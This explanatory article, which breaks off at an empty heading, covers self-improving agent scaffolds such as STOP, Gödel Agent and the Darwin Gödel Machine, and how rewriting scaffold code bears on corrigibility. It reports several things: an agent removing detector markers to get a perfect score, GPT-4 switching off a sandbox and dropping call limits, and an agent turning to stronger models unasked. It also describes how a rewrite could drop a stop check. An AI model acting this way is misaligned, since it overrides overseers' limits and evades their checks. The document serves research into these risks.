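# Self-improving agent scaffolds: whether rewriting one's own prompts and code is self-modification, and what that means for corrigibility

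## Models, scaffolds and corrigibility

A self-improving agent scaffold is software that surrounds a language model and that the model can rewrite. It includes the instructions the model receives, the tools it can use and the program that runs it. Rewriting the scaffold leaves the trained model itself unchanged. Early examples include the Self-Taught Optimizer (2023) and Gödel Agent (2024). *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known example, a coding agent that edits its own source code.

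Some of the code around a model exists to let people watch the agent, limit it or switch it off. A model that can rewrite the code around it may be able to rewrite that part too, which is why this software engineering topic involves corrigibility, a concept from AI safety. Roughly, an AI system is corrigible if it lets people correct it.

### A small coding agent

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. Its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusted, determine how it responds. On its own it cannot open a file or run a command, so a programmer wraps it in a program that can.

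That program can be short. The agent below has the same two tools as the Darwin Gödel Machine's initial agent: a bash tool, which runs commands, and an edit tool, which views and writes files. It adds a memory file, where the model leaves notes for later tasks, and a stop check, which lets overseers halt the agent.

```python
messages = [read("prompts/system.txt"), read("memory.md"), task]
while True:
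    reply = model(messages)
    if reply.tool_call is None:
        break
    if stop_requested():
        break
    result = run_tool(reply.tool_call)
    messages += [reply, result]
```

Suppose the task is a bug report saying that a calendar program rejects 29 February 2028. The first line joins the system prompt (standing instructions, such as "run the tests before you finish"), the notes in the memory file, and the bug report. The model's first reply contains a bash command that searches the project for the function that reads dates. Before running it, the scaffold calls `stop_requested()`, which checks a switch that the overseers control. The switch is off, so the command runs, and the last line adds its output to the messages. The loop then calls the model again with the longer list. The second reply edits `dates.py` to correct the leap-year rule, and the third runs the tests, which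 pass. The fourth adds a note to `memory.md` that this project's tests need a time zone setting. The fifth contains no tool call, so the loop ends.

Had an overseer flipped the switch after the edit, the loop would have ended before the tests ran, whatever the model's reply contained.

The agent's own parts are also files on a disk. If the agent has permission to write to them, the edit tool works on `agent.py`, which contains the loop, just as it works on `dates.py`.

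| Part | Where it is | A change the model could write |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | `prompts/system.txt` | Tell the model to reproduce a bug before fixing it |
| Memory | `memory.md` | Add, merge or delete notes |
| Edit tool | `tools/edit.py` | Replace one passage instead of the whole file |
| Loop | `agent.py` | Try a task three times and pick the best result |
| Stop check | two lines of `agent.py`, plus the function they call | Move it, run it once per task, or leave it out |
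| Weights | the model provider's servers | None, with these tools |

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on this. Zhang and colleagues define self-improvement as a coding task whose target is the agent's own code. A second model reads the logs of a failed task and proposes one improvement as a bug report, which the agent handles like any other. One improvement their system produced is the finer-grained edit tool in the table. Such a change takes effect when the program next starts and loads the new files.

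Commercial agents have similar stop checks. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users can attach "hooks", which are shell commands that run at fixed points. A PreToolUse hook runs before a tool call and can block it. The hook is an entry in a settings file, often accompanied by a small script, and a user can ask the model to write it. According to Anthropic's guide, a hook that runs only on the file-editing tools won't catch changes the model makes through shell commands in the bash tool.

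A programmer could also put the stop rule into the system prompt, as a sentence telling the model to halt on request, but this is weaker than a check in the code. Anthropic says that in its own product, instructions in a prompt shape what the model tries to do, while the program enforces the permission rules. A check in the code works even when the model ignores its instructions, but it stops working when someone or something changes the code.

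### Changing the weights and changing the scaffold

The scaffold is everything around the model that makes it an agent. Recent papers also call it the harness, which Liu and Han (2026) describe in *What Does a Harness Buy?* as the system prompt, the tools and the handling of the conversation. The agent is the model and the scaffold running together.

In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) write an agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the scaffold. They divide the scaffold into prompts, memory, tools and control logic, written Σ = (p, m, T, g). Control logic includes safety constraints, so in their scheme the stop check is part of Σ, along with the loop it interrupts.

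Changing θ requires training, which means collecting examples or rewards, running a procedure that adjusts the weights, and storing the result. This takes access to the weights, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually lacks. Changing Σ only requires saving a file. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) lists this as an advantage of the method, along with the fact that people can read the edits and compare versions. Someone comparing two versions of `agent.py` would see at once that two lines had been deleted, whereas two sets of weights differ in a great many numbers, and working out what the difference does can take further experiments.

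Some things alter an agent's behaviour without changing the agent in this sense. The list of messages grows with every step and strongly affects what the model does next, but it is discarded when the task ends. Ren and colleagues treat it as temporary state, outside both θ and Σ. Wei and colleagues likewise exclude appending logs under fixed rules, though learning a reusable procedure can count. The memory file is a borderline case. A note about a time zone is little more than a record, but a note telling the model to skip the tests for small fixes is an instruction that every later run will load.

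Scaffold rewriting, in what follows, means a change to the scaffold that the model inside it writes and that persists into later runs.

### One model in two scaffolds

A model with fixed weights can behave very differently from one scaffold to another, because the scaffold controls what goes into the model and what happens to its output. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a control loop. At each step the model receives only the part of the agent's state that the scaffold places in its input, and it retains nothing between steps unless the scaffold supplies it again. If the last line of the example program were deleted, the same model would probably search for the date function over and over, because no result would reach it.

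The scaffold can have a large effect on a model's score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.0% of 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, in the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting scaffold. It solved 59.5% in the best scaffold the system found, although Zhang and colleagues had run the search with a different model. On *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long workflows in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 had a pass rate of 92.3% in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold made almost no difference for GLM-5.1 on the same test, where its results in four scaffolds were within one percentage point of each other.

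Other studies have measured much smaller effects from changing the scaffold. Liu and Han ran seven models in three scaffolds, all finished products, and, unlike most earlier researchers, reran the same combinations with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, swapping the scaffold changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, as did an unchanged rerun. On a larger set, the scores differed by no more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons between two scaffolds. Among the other four, the scaffold OpenCode trailed its rivals by 8 to 9 points with one model and led one of them by 14 with another. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which crossed three models with three scaffolds on 642 tasks, attributes 0.3% of the variation in outcomes to the scaffold, 2.7% to the model and 32% to the task.

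These results conflict less than they seem to. Liu and Han compared products that their makers had already tuned, whereas the 40-point gap is between a deliberately simple starting agent and a heavily revised descendant. Liu and Han also cite an experiment in which ten runs of one unchanged setup varied by up to 6 points, so noise could explain small differences between scaffolds but not a 40-point gap. Changing the scaffold can therefore greatly change what a fixed model achieves, though any particular change may have little effect.

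Task scores are an incomplete measure of behaviour. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports how well four models followed banking conduct rules in five scaffolds, with 156 cases for each combination. Qwen3.8-flash-next handled 93.6% of cases correctly when the scaffold included a reviewer and 82.1% when the model could find the rules only by searching. The scaffold made no detectable difference for deepseek-v4.1-flash. The evidence that the effect varies by model is suggestive at this sample size (p = 0.07). The stop check is a more extreme case, because deleting it would not change any benchmark score if nobody pressed stop during the test.

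### What corrigibility means

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators step in to correct it, despite a rational agent's default incentives to resist. An agent that pursues some goal will usually achieve less of it if people switch the agent off or give it a different goal, so it has a reason to prevent both, even without malice or fear. Later definitions specify who may make the corrections and how. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, requires that the agent not resist changes by "authorized parties", and Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, refers to changes that people request through designated channels. The restriction is sensible because an agent that let any stranger rewrite it would be insecure.

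In the example agent, the designated channel is the overseers' switch, which works through two lines of code. Soares and colleagues observe that it is easy to make a simple system shut down at the press of a button. The problem they study arises when a system is capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code or building new agents that lack it. They were thinking of machines with far more general intelligence than those of 2015, but any agent with an edit tool and write access to `agent.py` already has the means to disable its shutdown code.

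It also needs no motive. Suppose the model is asked to make the agent faster, so it rewrites the loop from scratch to run several tool calls at once and leaves out the call to `stop_requested()`. The tests pass, the new version replaces the old one, and the overseers' switch no longer works. The model's weights haven't changed. Asked whether it would accept being shut down, it might give the same cooperative answer as the day before, and the answer would be sincere in whatever sense a model's answers can be. Even so, the overseers couldn't use the switch to stop the agent.

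An engineer can test an ordinary program's stop check once and rely on it until somebody changes the code. When an agent can change its own code, a test of today's version is limited evidence about next month's. Soares and colleagues required that a corrigible system remain corrigible as it modifies itself or creates new subsystems. Holtman's proposed design tries to meet this requirement by giving the agent an incentive to protect the key elements of its safety layer. The coding agent above has no such layer, only two lines in a file it can edit.

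### Acceptance tests and authorisation gates

Most builders of self-improving agents put a barrier between a proposed edit and the next version. People tend to call any such barrier a gate, but the word covers two different things.

An acceptance test is an automatic rule that keeps an edit if measured performance is good enough. The Darwin Gödel Machine has a lenient one: a new version enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, and its benchmark score then affects how often the system builds on it. Wei and colleagues derive a much stricter rule. Suppose the system tries at most K edits in each of T rounds, and scores each edit on m fresh tasks with a loss between 0 for success and 1 for failure. Let D be the edited agent's average loss minus the old agent's on those tasks. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true difference is no greater than

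D + √(2 ln(KT/δ) / m)

for every edit at once. The rule accepts an edit only if this quantity is below zero. With 5 edits a round, 20 rounds, 1,000 tasks and δ = 0.05, the square root comes to about 0.12, so an edited agent has to cut its failure rate by more than 12 percentage points to get in. That is a demanding standard. The faster loop with no stop check would still meet it if it solved enough extra tasks, because nothing in D depends on whether the switch works.

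An authorisation gate is a rule that a change to the agent takes effect only if its overseers, or a check they control, permit it. Claude Code has a version of this. Its protected paths include parts of the agent's own configuration, and Anthropic states that the program never automatically approves writes to them, except in sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permissions. The rule applies regardless of the edit's quality, so even an excellent improvement to a protected file has to wait for permission.

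A system can require both a good score and human approval before a revision enters the agent. Wei and colleagues, for instance, use the single word "admission" for this step and allow that it may involve both. But a good score is no evidence that a human approved the revision, and calling a self-improving agent "gated" doesn't specify which it requires.

Two questions remain, and they need separate answers. The first is whether rewriting a scaffold is self-modification, in the sense that matters to writers on corrigibility, when the weights never change. The second is whether an authorisation gate on self-modification should cover it. Someone who reserves the term for changes to the weights might still want a gate in front of `agent.py`, because that file contains the stop check. One could also call every scaffold edit self-modification and still think it absurd to require a signature for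 each new line in `memory.md`.

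## Early systems that improve their own improvement code

When a coding agent rewrites its own edit tool, it writes the new tool with the old one and makes every later change with the new one. If the new tool is better, later improvements become easier, including further improvements to the tool. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. I. J. Good speculated in the 1960s about an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design machines better than itself. A mathematically exact version of the idea appeared in 2003, two decades before the first attempt with a language model. The language-model systems kept much of its structure but replaced the required proof that each change was worth making with a test score.

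### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite raises its expected utility. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose work on self-referring formulas inspired it. Nobody has built a complete Gödel machine.

The machine's software, p, has two parts that run side by side. The problem solver acts in the world and collects rewards, while the proof searcher looks for mathematical proofs about the machine itself. The searcher works from axioms that the designer writes into p, which state what each hardware instruction does, how the environment may respond, what counts as reward and what the text of p is. Because that text includes the proof searcher, the searcher can prove theorems about its own code.

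Utility is normally the total reward the machine can expect between now and the end of its life at time T:

u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the machine's internal state, Env is the state of its surroundings and r is the reward at each moment. The proof searcher looks for a rewriting program, called *switchprog*, together with a proof of a "target theorem":

u(run switchprog now) > u(leave p as it is and keep searching)

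When the machine finds such a pair, it runs switchprog, which can replace all of p, including the proof searcher. The only parts it cannot change are those the hardware reserves, such as the clock.

If the machine leaves p unchanged, the search continues, so the right-hand side already includes the value of any better rewrite the search would find later. If waiting were better, the target theorem would be false, and a machine with sound axioms could not prove it. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite globally optimal, though only relative to the machine's current axioms and proof searcher.

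The theorem also covers the effects of later rewrites. Suppose switchprog would install a faster proof searcher with a bug that lets bad rewrites through. The damage from those rewrites counts against running switchprog, so the proof fails unless the extra speed outweighs the damage. The machine doesn't need a hierarchy of systems checking one another, which Schmidhuber describes as collapsing all the meta-levels into one.

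Schmidhuber's Gödel machine may even delete its own proof searcher, the part that looks for improvements. This could happen in an environment he imagines, where the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action forever, as fast as possible, and searching takes time away from that action.

Under the same rule, the machine can adopt a new utility function only after proving that the switch is good according to the old one. Schmidhuber offers this as reassurance that the machine cannot swap its goal for a bogus one that promises easy rewards. It is less reassuring to Soares and colleagues' way of thinking, since they worried about agents with an incentive to resist correction. If the designers got the goal wrong, the machine has no reason to accept a correction that scores worse under the old goal, and a rewrite that blocked the correction could count as an improvement.

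### Why proof is out of reach in practice

Some target theorems are easy to prove. If a rewrite doubles the speed of a proof-searching subroutine and takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime to install, the machine can prove that the rewrite is worth making without calculating the exact utility of making it or of not making it.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites its own code only when it can prove the rewrite is useful, which isn't always possible. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic, with axioms that a program can list, leaves some true statements unprovable, and the usefulness of a particular rewrite may be one of them. A machine with limited time and memory will also miss proofs that take too long to find. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine will ignore any improvement it can't prove, and says humans face the same limits. But engineers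 constantly make useful changes without proving anything about them.

For an agent built on a language model, the first problem is finding suitable axioms. Proving that the Darwin Gödel Machine's finer-grained edit tool raises expected utility would require axioms about which bugs users will report next year, and about what a network with billions of weights will write when its prompt describes a different tool. Schmidhuber addresses uncertainty by adding the standard axioms of probability theory. These let the machine reason about chances, but somebody still has to supply true statements about this environment and this model that are strong enough to prove the tool's benefit, and engineers have only noisy test results.

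*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same difficulty by replacing the proof with a statistical certificate. The procedure keeps the search for edits separate from the tests that confirm them, and divides a fixed error allowance across the whole sequence of edits. If the tests are valid, the chance of ever accepting an edit that doesn't help stays below a level the user chooses. Wei and colleagues' acceptance rule is similar. In both, a strict test takes more resources to run and rejects some real improvements.

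Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) also prove, in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, that no automatic test that always finishes, whether it uses proofs or scores, can accept every real improvement and nothing else. Suppose an agent p outputs 0 on a task where the right answer is 1, and a candidate replacement q contains a copy of the test. When q runs, it applies the test to the proposal to replace p with q, which is possible because Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code. It then outputs 0 if the test accepts and 1 if the test rejects. The test therefore either accepts an agent no better than p or rejects a real improvement.

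Moser and colleagues also show that letting the test use random numbers doesn't help, even if the test is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time. A sound proof searcher with a deadline would reject q and lose the improvement, a kind of loss Schmidhuber accepted.

No agent is likely to produce q by accident, but Moser and colleagues regard it as the formal counterpart of a familiar practical problem, a candidate that exploits its evaluator. They describe the usual workaround, which is to consider a finite list of candidates and run each for a limited time. The system can then measure them all and reliably find one that improves the time-limited score, if there is one. This does not guarantee that the agent's true performance improves, and they construct a chain of updates in which every step raises the time-limited score but lowers true performance.

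In the 1990s, before the Gödel machine of 2003, Schmidhuber and his co-workers built learning programs that modified themselves and periodically undid any modification that had not been followed by faster reward. He considered the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, because measuring a change's results doesn't ensure that it was the best change available. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) finds that practical systems have since replaced the Gödel machine's proof requirement with statistical approximations and benchmark scores.

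### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, built the first system of this kind around a language model. It begins with a short program called an improver, which uses the model to improve other programs:

s′ = I(u, s, L)

I is the improver, s is the program it should improve, u is a utility function that scores programs, and L is the language model. The output s′ is a new program that ideally scores much higher than s. The improver receives the utility both as a function it can call and as a description, such as the function's source code, that goes into the model's prompt.

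The first improver, which a human writes, is very simple. In outline:

```python
def improve(utility, solution, model):
    prompt = ("Improve this program:\n" + solution
              + "\nThis function will score it:\n" + utility.description)
    candidates = model(prompt)     # several attempts
    return max(candidates, key=utility)
```

An improver is itself a program, so nothing prevents someone from passing its own source code in as `solution`. The missing piece is a utility function that scores improvers. STOP uses the meta-utility û, the average score of the programs an improver produces on a set D of training tasks:

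û(I) = (1/|D|) Σ u(I(u, s, L)), summed over the tasks (u, s) in D

With this in place, each round of self-improvement is a single call:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

The old improver appears twice on the right, once as the program that is running and once as the text it is working on.

Suppose one training task is to improve a weak program for a puzzle. In the first round, the seed improver I₀ puts its own source code and the description of û into a prompt, and GPT-4 returns several rewritten improvers. One of them keeps the three best solutions so far instead of one. To score this candidate, û runs it on the puzzle task. The candidate calls GPT-4 to look for improvements to the weak program and returns the best version it finds, which u then tests on instances of the puzzle. û repeats this for every training task and averages the results. If this candidate has the highest average, it becomes I₁.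 In the second round, I₁ does the rewriting, and it keeps the three best improvers found so far as it searches for a better one.

GPT-4 is not shown the puzzle while it rewrites the improver, and û is described only as an average score over some set of tasks, so the model can't write a trick for the puzzle into the improver. Any gain must come from a better way of searching. The method takes a lot of compute, though, because scoring one candidate requires running a complete improvement procedure with its own model calls.

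The meta-utility is an indirect measure. It measures how well an improver works on ordinary programs, and Zelikman and colleagues hope that an improver good at this will also be good at improving improvers. In an appendix they show that a direct definition is possible without circularity. A coin flip decides whether the optimising program works on an ordinary task (heads) or on producing a better optimiser (tails). After tails, the process repeats with the resulting optimiser. If heads has probability λ, the process uses 1/λ optimiser calls on average, and the final score reflects both abilities. They also warn that a program that reproduces itself under this process could as easily make scores worse as better, because only the seed that people wrote favours high scores.

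Zelikman and colleagues do offer one mathematical guarantee, a bound on how far û can stray from an improver's true expected score. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is smaller than

√((l ln a + ln(1/δ)) / n)

for every improver of at most l characters, where a is the number of different characters and n is the number of independent training tasks. For improvers of 2,000 characters, an alphabet of 100 and δ = 0.05, bringing the bound down to 0.1 takes about 920,000 tasks. The main experiment used five copies of one task. The bound shows that optimising û makes sense in principle, but it can't do the job of the Gödel machine's proof.

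### What STOP achieved with the models of 2023

The main experiment used a problem called learning parity with noise. Each example is a string of 10 bits, labeled by whether a hidden subset of those bits contains an odd number of ones, but some of the labels are wrong. A program has to use the examples to label new strings, and guessing gets about half of them right. Standard algebra solves the problem quickly when every label is correct, but computer scientists believe the version with wrong labels is intractable for long strings, though 10 bits are manageable.

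Zelikman and colleagues ran STOP five times with GPT-4 and tested each improver on 50 fresh instances. Average performance rose over one to three rounds. Individual runs sometimes got worse, partly by chance and partly because an improver that is better at improving puzzle programs isn't always better at improving improvers. For comparison, the seed improver scored 61%, and a greedy version, which repeatedly improved its best solution until it ran out of allotted model calls, scored 64.2%.

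They then took one of the better improvers, after four rounds on the parity problem, and tried it on five other tasks with no further changes:

| Task | Starting program | After seed improver | After self-improved improver | Gain over seed improver (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3SAT | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% | 53.9 |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% | 22.4 |
| Maxcut | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% | 15.5 |
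| String grid distance | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% | 12.4 |
| Modified quadratic assignment | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% | 1.5 |

The task in 3SAT is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, and in maxcut it is to divide a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Neither has much to do with parity, so the changes to the improver had made it better at searching for programs in general. The gain ranged from 54 points on 3SAT to under 2 on quadratic assignment. The researchers chose a strong improver for the test, so an average one would probably do less well.

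Many of the strategies GPT-4 wrote into the improver were textbook search methods. The most common was beam search, which keeps several promising solutions and expands the best of them. Others included simulated annealing and genetic algorithms, though some of the genetic algorithms were hopeless because they mutated random characters of source code. A few strategies resembled published scaffolds such as Tree of Thoughts. GPT-4 can't have copied these from the papers, because its training data ended in September 2021, before researchers invented them. When GPT-4 revised the improver, it often left out the written limits on its own calls, and in a small fraction of rewrites it switched off a sandbox.

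With weaker models, the average went down. Only 3 of 25 runs with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, gained at least 3%. The seed improver scored 65% with GPT-3.5, higher than with GPT-4, whose more ambitious solutions tended to run out of time, so the starting point doesn't explain the decline. GPT-3.5 often had reasonable ideas but implemented them badly. For example, one rewrite replaced strings at random with a small probability per line, which did little harm to a short puzzle program but much more to the longer improver. In other runs, the least bad candidate was an improver that mistakenly returned its input unchanged. When applied to itself, it could only return itself, so progress stopped. Mixtral, an openly available model, declined more slowly because most of its edits were harmless, such as better documentation.

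These models are now several generations old, and the need for a capable model looks less restrictive than it did. *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 was competitive with two purpose-built procedures at improving agents' reusable skills when it followed neither and chose at each turn what to inspect or revise. It is less clear that rewriting the scaffold is the best use of the computation. *Dalek* (2026) cites an experiment that compared automatically rewriting harnesses with simply spending more computation on each task, using the same feedback and computing budget. The rewritten harnesses didn't consistently do better, and their gains carried over poorly to new tasks. The greedy improver in the parity experiment provided an early, limited comparison of this kind.

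Zelikman and colleagues write that STOP "is not full recursive self-improvement", because the language model itself doesn't change. They contrast it with Good's and Schmidhuber's proposals, in which the system could refine every aspect of its code. In STOP, the model rewrites only the improver, not the loop that runs the rounds or the function that computes û.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang use a taxonomy by Roman Yampolskiy that separates three things: changing one's code at all, improving one's performance within a fixed framework, and improving one's capacity to improve. They place virtually all current systems at the middle level. STOP doesn't fit neatly there, because the transfer table shows that its improver became better at improving unfamiliar programs. But a few rounds of gains from one family of models are weak evidence for a process in which each improvement could keep leading to more.

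### Gödel Agent

*Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) puts the task-solving code and the code that revises it into one running program and lets a language model change both. The name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but Gödel Agent does not prove anything about its changes.

Yin and colleagues describe it by contrast with ordinary automated agent design. Call the agent's method for solving tasks its policy, π, and let r be the score it earns. In Meta Agent Search, a system from earlier in 2024 in which a model invents new agents, a learning algorithm I updates the policy, πₜ₊₁ = I(πₜ, rₜ), and I stays as its human authors wrote it. Gödel Agent updates the two together:

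(πₜ₊₁, Iₜ₊₁) = Iₜ(πₜ, Iₜ, rₜ, g), where rₜ = U(E, πₜ)

Here g is the goal stated in words, and U scores only the policy π in an environment E, for instance on a set of math problems with known answers. STOP scored each new improver by the programs it produced, whereas a change to Gödel Agent's learning algorithm affects the score only later, if it makes the policy better or worse.

In each round a language model chooses among four basic actions:

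- `self_inspect` reads the current code of the policy and the learning algorithm.
- `interact` runs the policy on the task and returns its score.
- `self_update` rewrites the policy, the learning algorithm or both.
- `continue_improve` starts another round.

The list itself is code, so the agent can extend it.

The example agent in the previous section edited files, and its changes took effect the next time the program started. Gödel Agent edits itself in running memory. It is written in Python, which looks up a function by name each time the function is called, so the agent can replace the function behind a name while the program is running, a technique called monkey patching. A loop already in progress would keep following its old instructions, so Yin and colleagues wrote the main routine as a function that calls itself, and each new call uses the latest version. The agent's behaviour can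 therefore change while the program file stays the same, and an overseer comparing two versions of the file would find no difference unless the program also saved or logged its edits.

Yin and colleagues say they want to eliminate the human design prior, meaning the assumptions that people build into an agent, but the system they ran still contained quite a few. They gave the agent a starting policy and four extra aids: a step for reasoning before acting, error handling, a tool for running code and a tool for calling a language model. On MGSM, a multilingual set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 64.2% to 50.8% without the reasoning step and to 49.4% without error handling. Removing either of the other two lowered accuracy less, since the agent could write its own replacement. The instructions also suggested techniques, including debates between models and assigning the model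 different roles.

### Results, and a call to a stronger model

The experiments covered four benchmarks: DROP for reading comprehension, MGSM, MMLU for general knowledge and GPQA for graduate-level science. On each benchmark, the agent ran six separate self-improvement cycles of at most 30 rounds, starting from a policy that simply asks the model to reason step by step. In the main comparison, GPT-3.5 answered the test questions, but the stronger GPT-4o did the self-editing. The figures for rival methods come from the Meta Agent Search paper.

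| Method | DROP | MGSM | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 64.2 | 28.0 | 65.4 | 29.2 |
| Meta Agent Search | 79.4 | 53.4 | 69.6 | 34.6 |
| Gödel Agent, restricted to GPT-3.5 for answers | 80.9 | 64.2 | 70.9 | 34.9 |
| Gödel Agent, unrestricted | 90.5 | 90.6 | 87.9 | 55.7 |

(DROP scores are F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer. The rest are percentages correct.)

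The restricted agent clearly beat Meta Agent Search on MGSM, by 11 points. On the other three benchmarks its lead was at most 1.5 points, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. A complete run across the four benchmarks cost about $15, compared with $300 for Meta Agent Search. The final policies combined known techniques. For MMLU, the agent wrote a policy that gives GPT-3.5 a few worked examples, collects five answers and returns the most frequent one.

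The unrestricted agent did far better on all four. Yin and colleagues attribute this mainly to the agent having begun, without being told to, to send requests to more powerful models such as GPT-4o in some tasks. The bottom row therefore provides little evidence about agent design, because it compares an agent that could call GPT-4o with rivals that used GPT-3.5.

A scaffold edit can change which model an agent uses. In the restricted agent's published policies, the model is set by an ordinary argument in the code, `model='gpt-3.5-turbo'`, so anyone who can edit the policy can substitute another model. In Ren and colleagues' notation, where an agent is a pair of weights θ and scaffold Σ, such an edit to Σ brings in a different θ without any training. The weights the agent was using changed even though the weights of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o themselves stayed the same.

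An edit can also remove the language model from the task. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with the basic arithmetic operations to make 24. Gödel Agent began by asking a language model for the answer. After six failed attempts to improve this method, it replaced it with a program that searches through combinations of numbers and operations, and accuracy reached 100%. In other runs it kept the language model and added a check written in code, for a gain of over 10%. It also revised its own improvement code in these runs, adding a more detailed analysis of errors and the ability to try several changes in parallel.

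Those additions make it plausible that the agent improved its own way of improving, but the experiments don't measure how much they helped. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) makes a related criticism of this line of work, including STOP, Gödel Agent and the Darwin Gödel Machine. The original papers report gains at the end of a run and the effect of removing components, but neither result shows whether a particular edit addressed the failure that prompted it. Yin and colleagues do rule out pure luck on MGSM. Thirty independent samples from GPT-4o, using the initial policy's prompt, all scored around 30%, while the self-improving agent scored well above that.

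### When the improvement code breaks

Yin and colleagues also ran 100 optimisation trials on MGSM to see how often self-editing goes wrong. In 92% of trials, performance dropped at some point and later recovered, at least in part. In 14%, the agent finished worse than it began. In 4%, the run ended unexpectedly, typically because the agent's edits to its improvement module had made further self-improvement impossible.

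Bad edits to the policy were common but usually temporary. When its score fell, the agent could try something else or go back to an earlier version. When an edit raised an error, the error handler stopped the current sequence of actions and passed the error message to the next round. Both remedies require a next round, and an edit that breaks the improvement module can prevent it from happening. A Gödel machine would have had to prove before making an edit that it was worthwhile, taking into account its effect on all later changes.

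The crash at least made the damage visible. The loss of a stop check would not have shown up in the MGSM score.

STOP and Gödel Agent each build on a single current version of themselves, which makes such mistakes more damaging because a bad edit can become the starting point for everything that follows. Zelikman and colleagues list the single improver among STOP's limitations and suggest that a population of improvers might work better. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a population, keeping an archive of earlier agents that the search can return to.

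## How the Darwin Gödel Machine works and what it achieved

The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive starts with one simple coding agent and grows by adding modified copies of the agents already in it. Zhang and colleagues ran the search on two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real bugs in Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of smaller exercises in six programming languages. Each main run lasted 80 iterations and produced one new agent per iteration. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all the edits. The agents ran on the same model in the SWE-bench tests and on OpenAI's o3-mini in the Polyglot tests.

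### One iteration, step by step

An iteration starts by drawing a parent from the archive at random, with better odds for agents that score well and have few children. Each agent's weight in the draw is

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is its benchmark score, between 0 and 1, and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. With three agents in the archive, the odds might look like this:

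| Agent's score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 24% |
| 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 65% |
| 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 11% |

The 40% agent is the most likely choice because the search has not yet built on it. The rule excludes only agents with a perfect score, so even the weakest agent has some chance of being chosen.

Next, a separate OpenAI reasoning model, o1, diagnoses one of the parent's failures. It receives the parent's code, the log of the failed task, the patch the parent wrote, the benchmark's hidden tests and the test results. It lists possible improvements, picks one and writes it up as a GitHub issue, a request for a change to a software project. It is instructed to propose changes that would help on any project. Zhang and colleagues chose o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available to them, and they see no fundamental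 obstacle to an agent diagnosing itself.

Showing o1 the hidden tests is risky because o1 could propose an edit that hard-codes the answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this. However, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a public summary by Sakana AI, which ran the project with a University of British Columbia lab, describes a separate experiment in which an agent got a perfect score by removing markers that a detector relied on.

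The parent then receives the issue and a copy of its own repository, and edits the copy as it would any other project. The edited copy is the child, and the parent stays in the archive unchanged.

The child first attempts 10 benchmark tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, a child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two agents in the archive goes on to another 140, for a total of 200. The stages save money, since testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. They also give the strongest agents more accurate scores. The 200 tasks aren't very varied, however, since they all come from three Python projects, and 153 come from just one, the web framework Django.

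Finally, the system adds the child to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. In the SWE-bench run, 51.3% of children met this condition, and the system discarded the rest.

### Why tests, and why an archive

Proving that an edit will help is impractical for an agent built on a language model, so Zhang and colleagues test each edit instead. Even a seemingly useful addition, such as a tool for running tests, may confuse the model on projects unlike those the tool was tuned for. The researchers compare their method to biological evolution, in which mutations occur without being checked in advance and selection acts on the results.

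Schmidhuber's target theorem takes later rewrites into account, but a benchmark score measures only how well the child does now. A system that kept only improvements could therefore discard an agent whose descendants would have been excellent, and get stuck with a version that no single edit improves.

The archive reduces that risk by keeping weaker agents available as parents. In the SWE-bench run, two of the best agent's ancestors, created at iterations 4 and 56, scored below their parents. The search continued from both and eventually found agents better than all their predecessors. The archive also allows several attempts at one idea. For example, different agents implemented finer file editing in different ways, and their scores varied a lot.

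### Scores and edits

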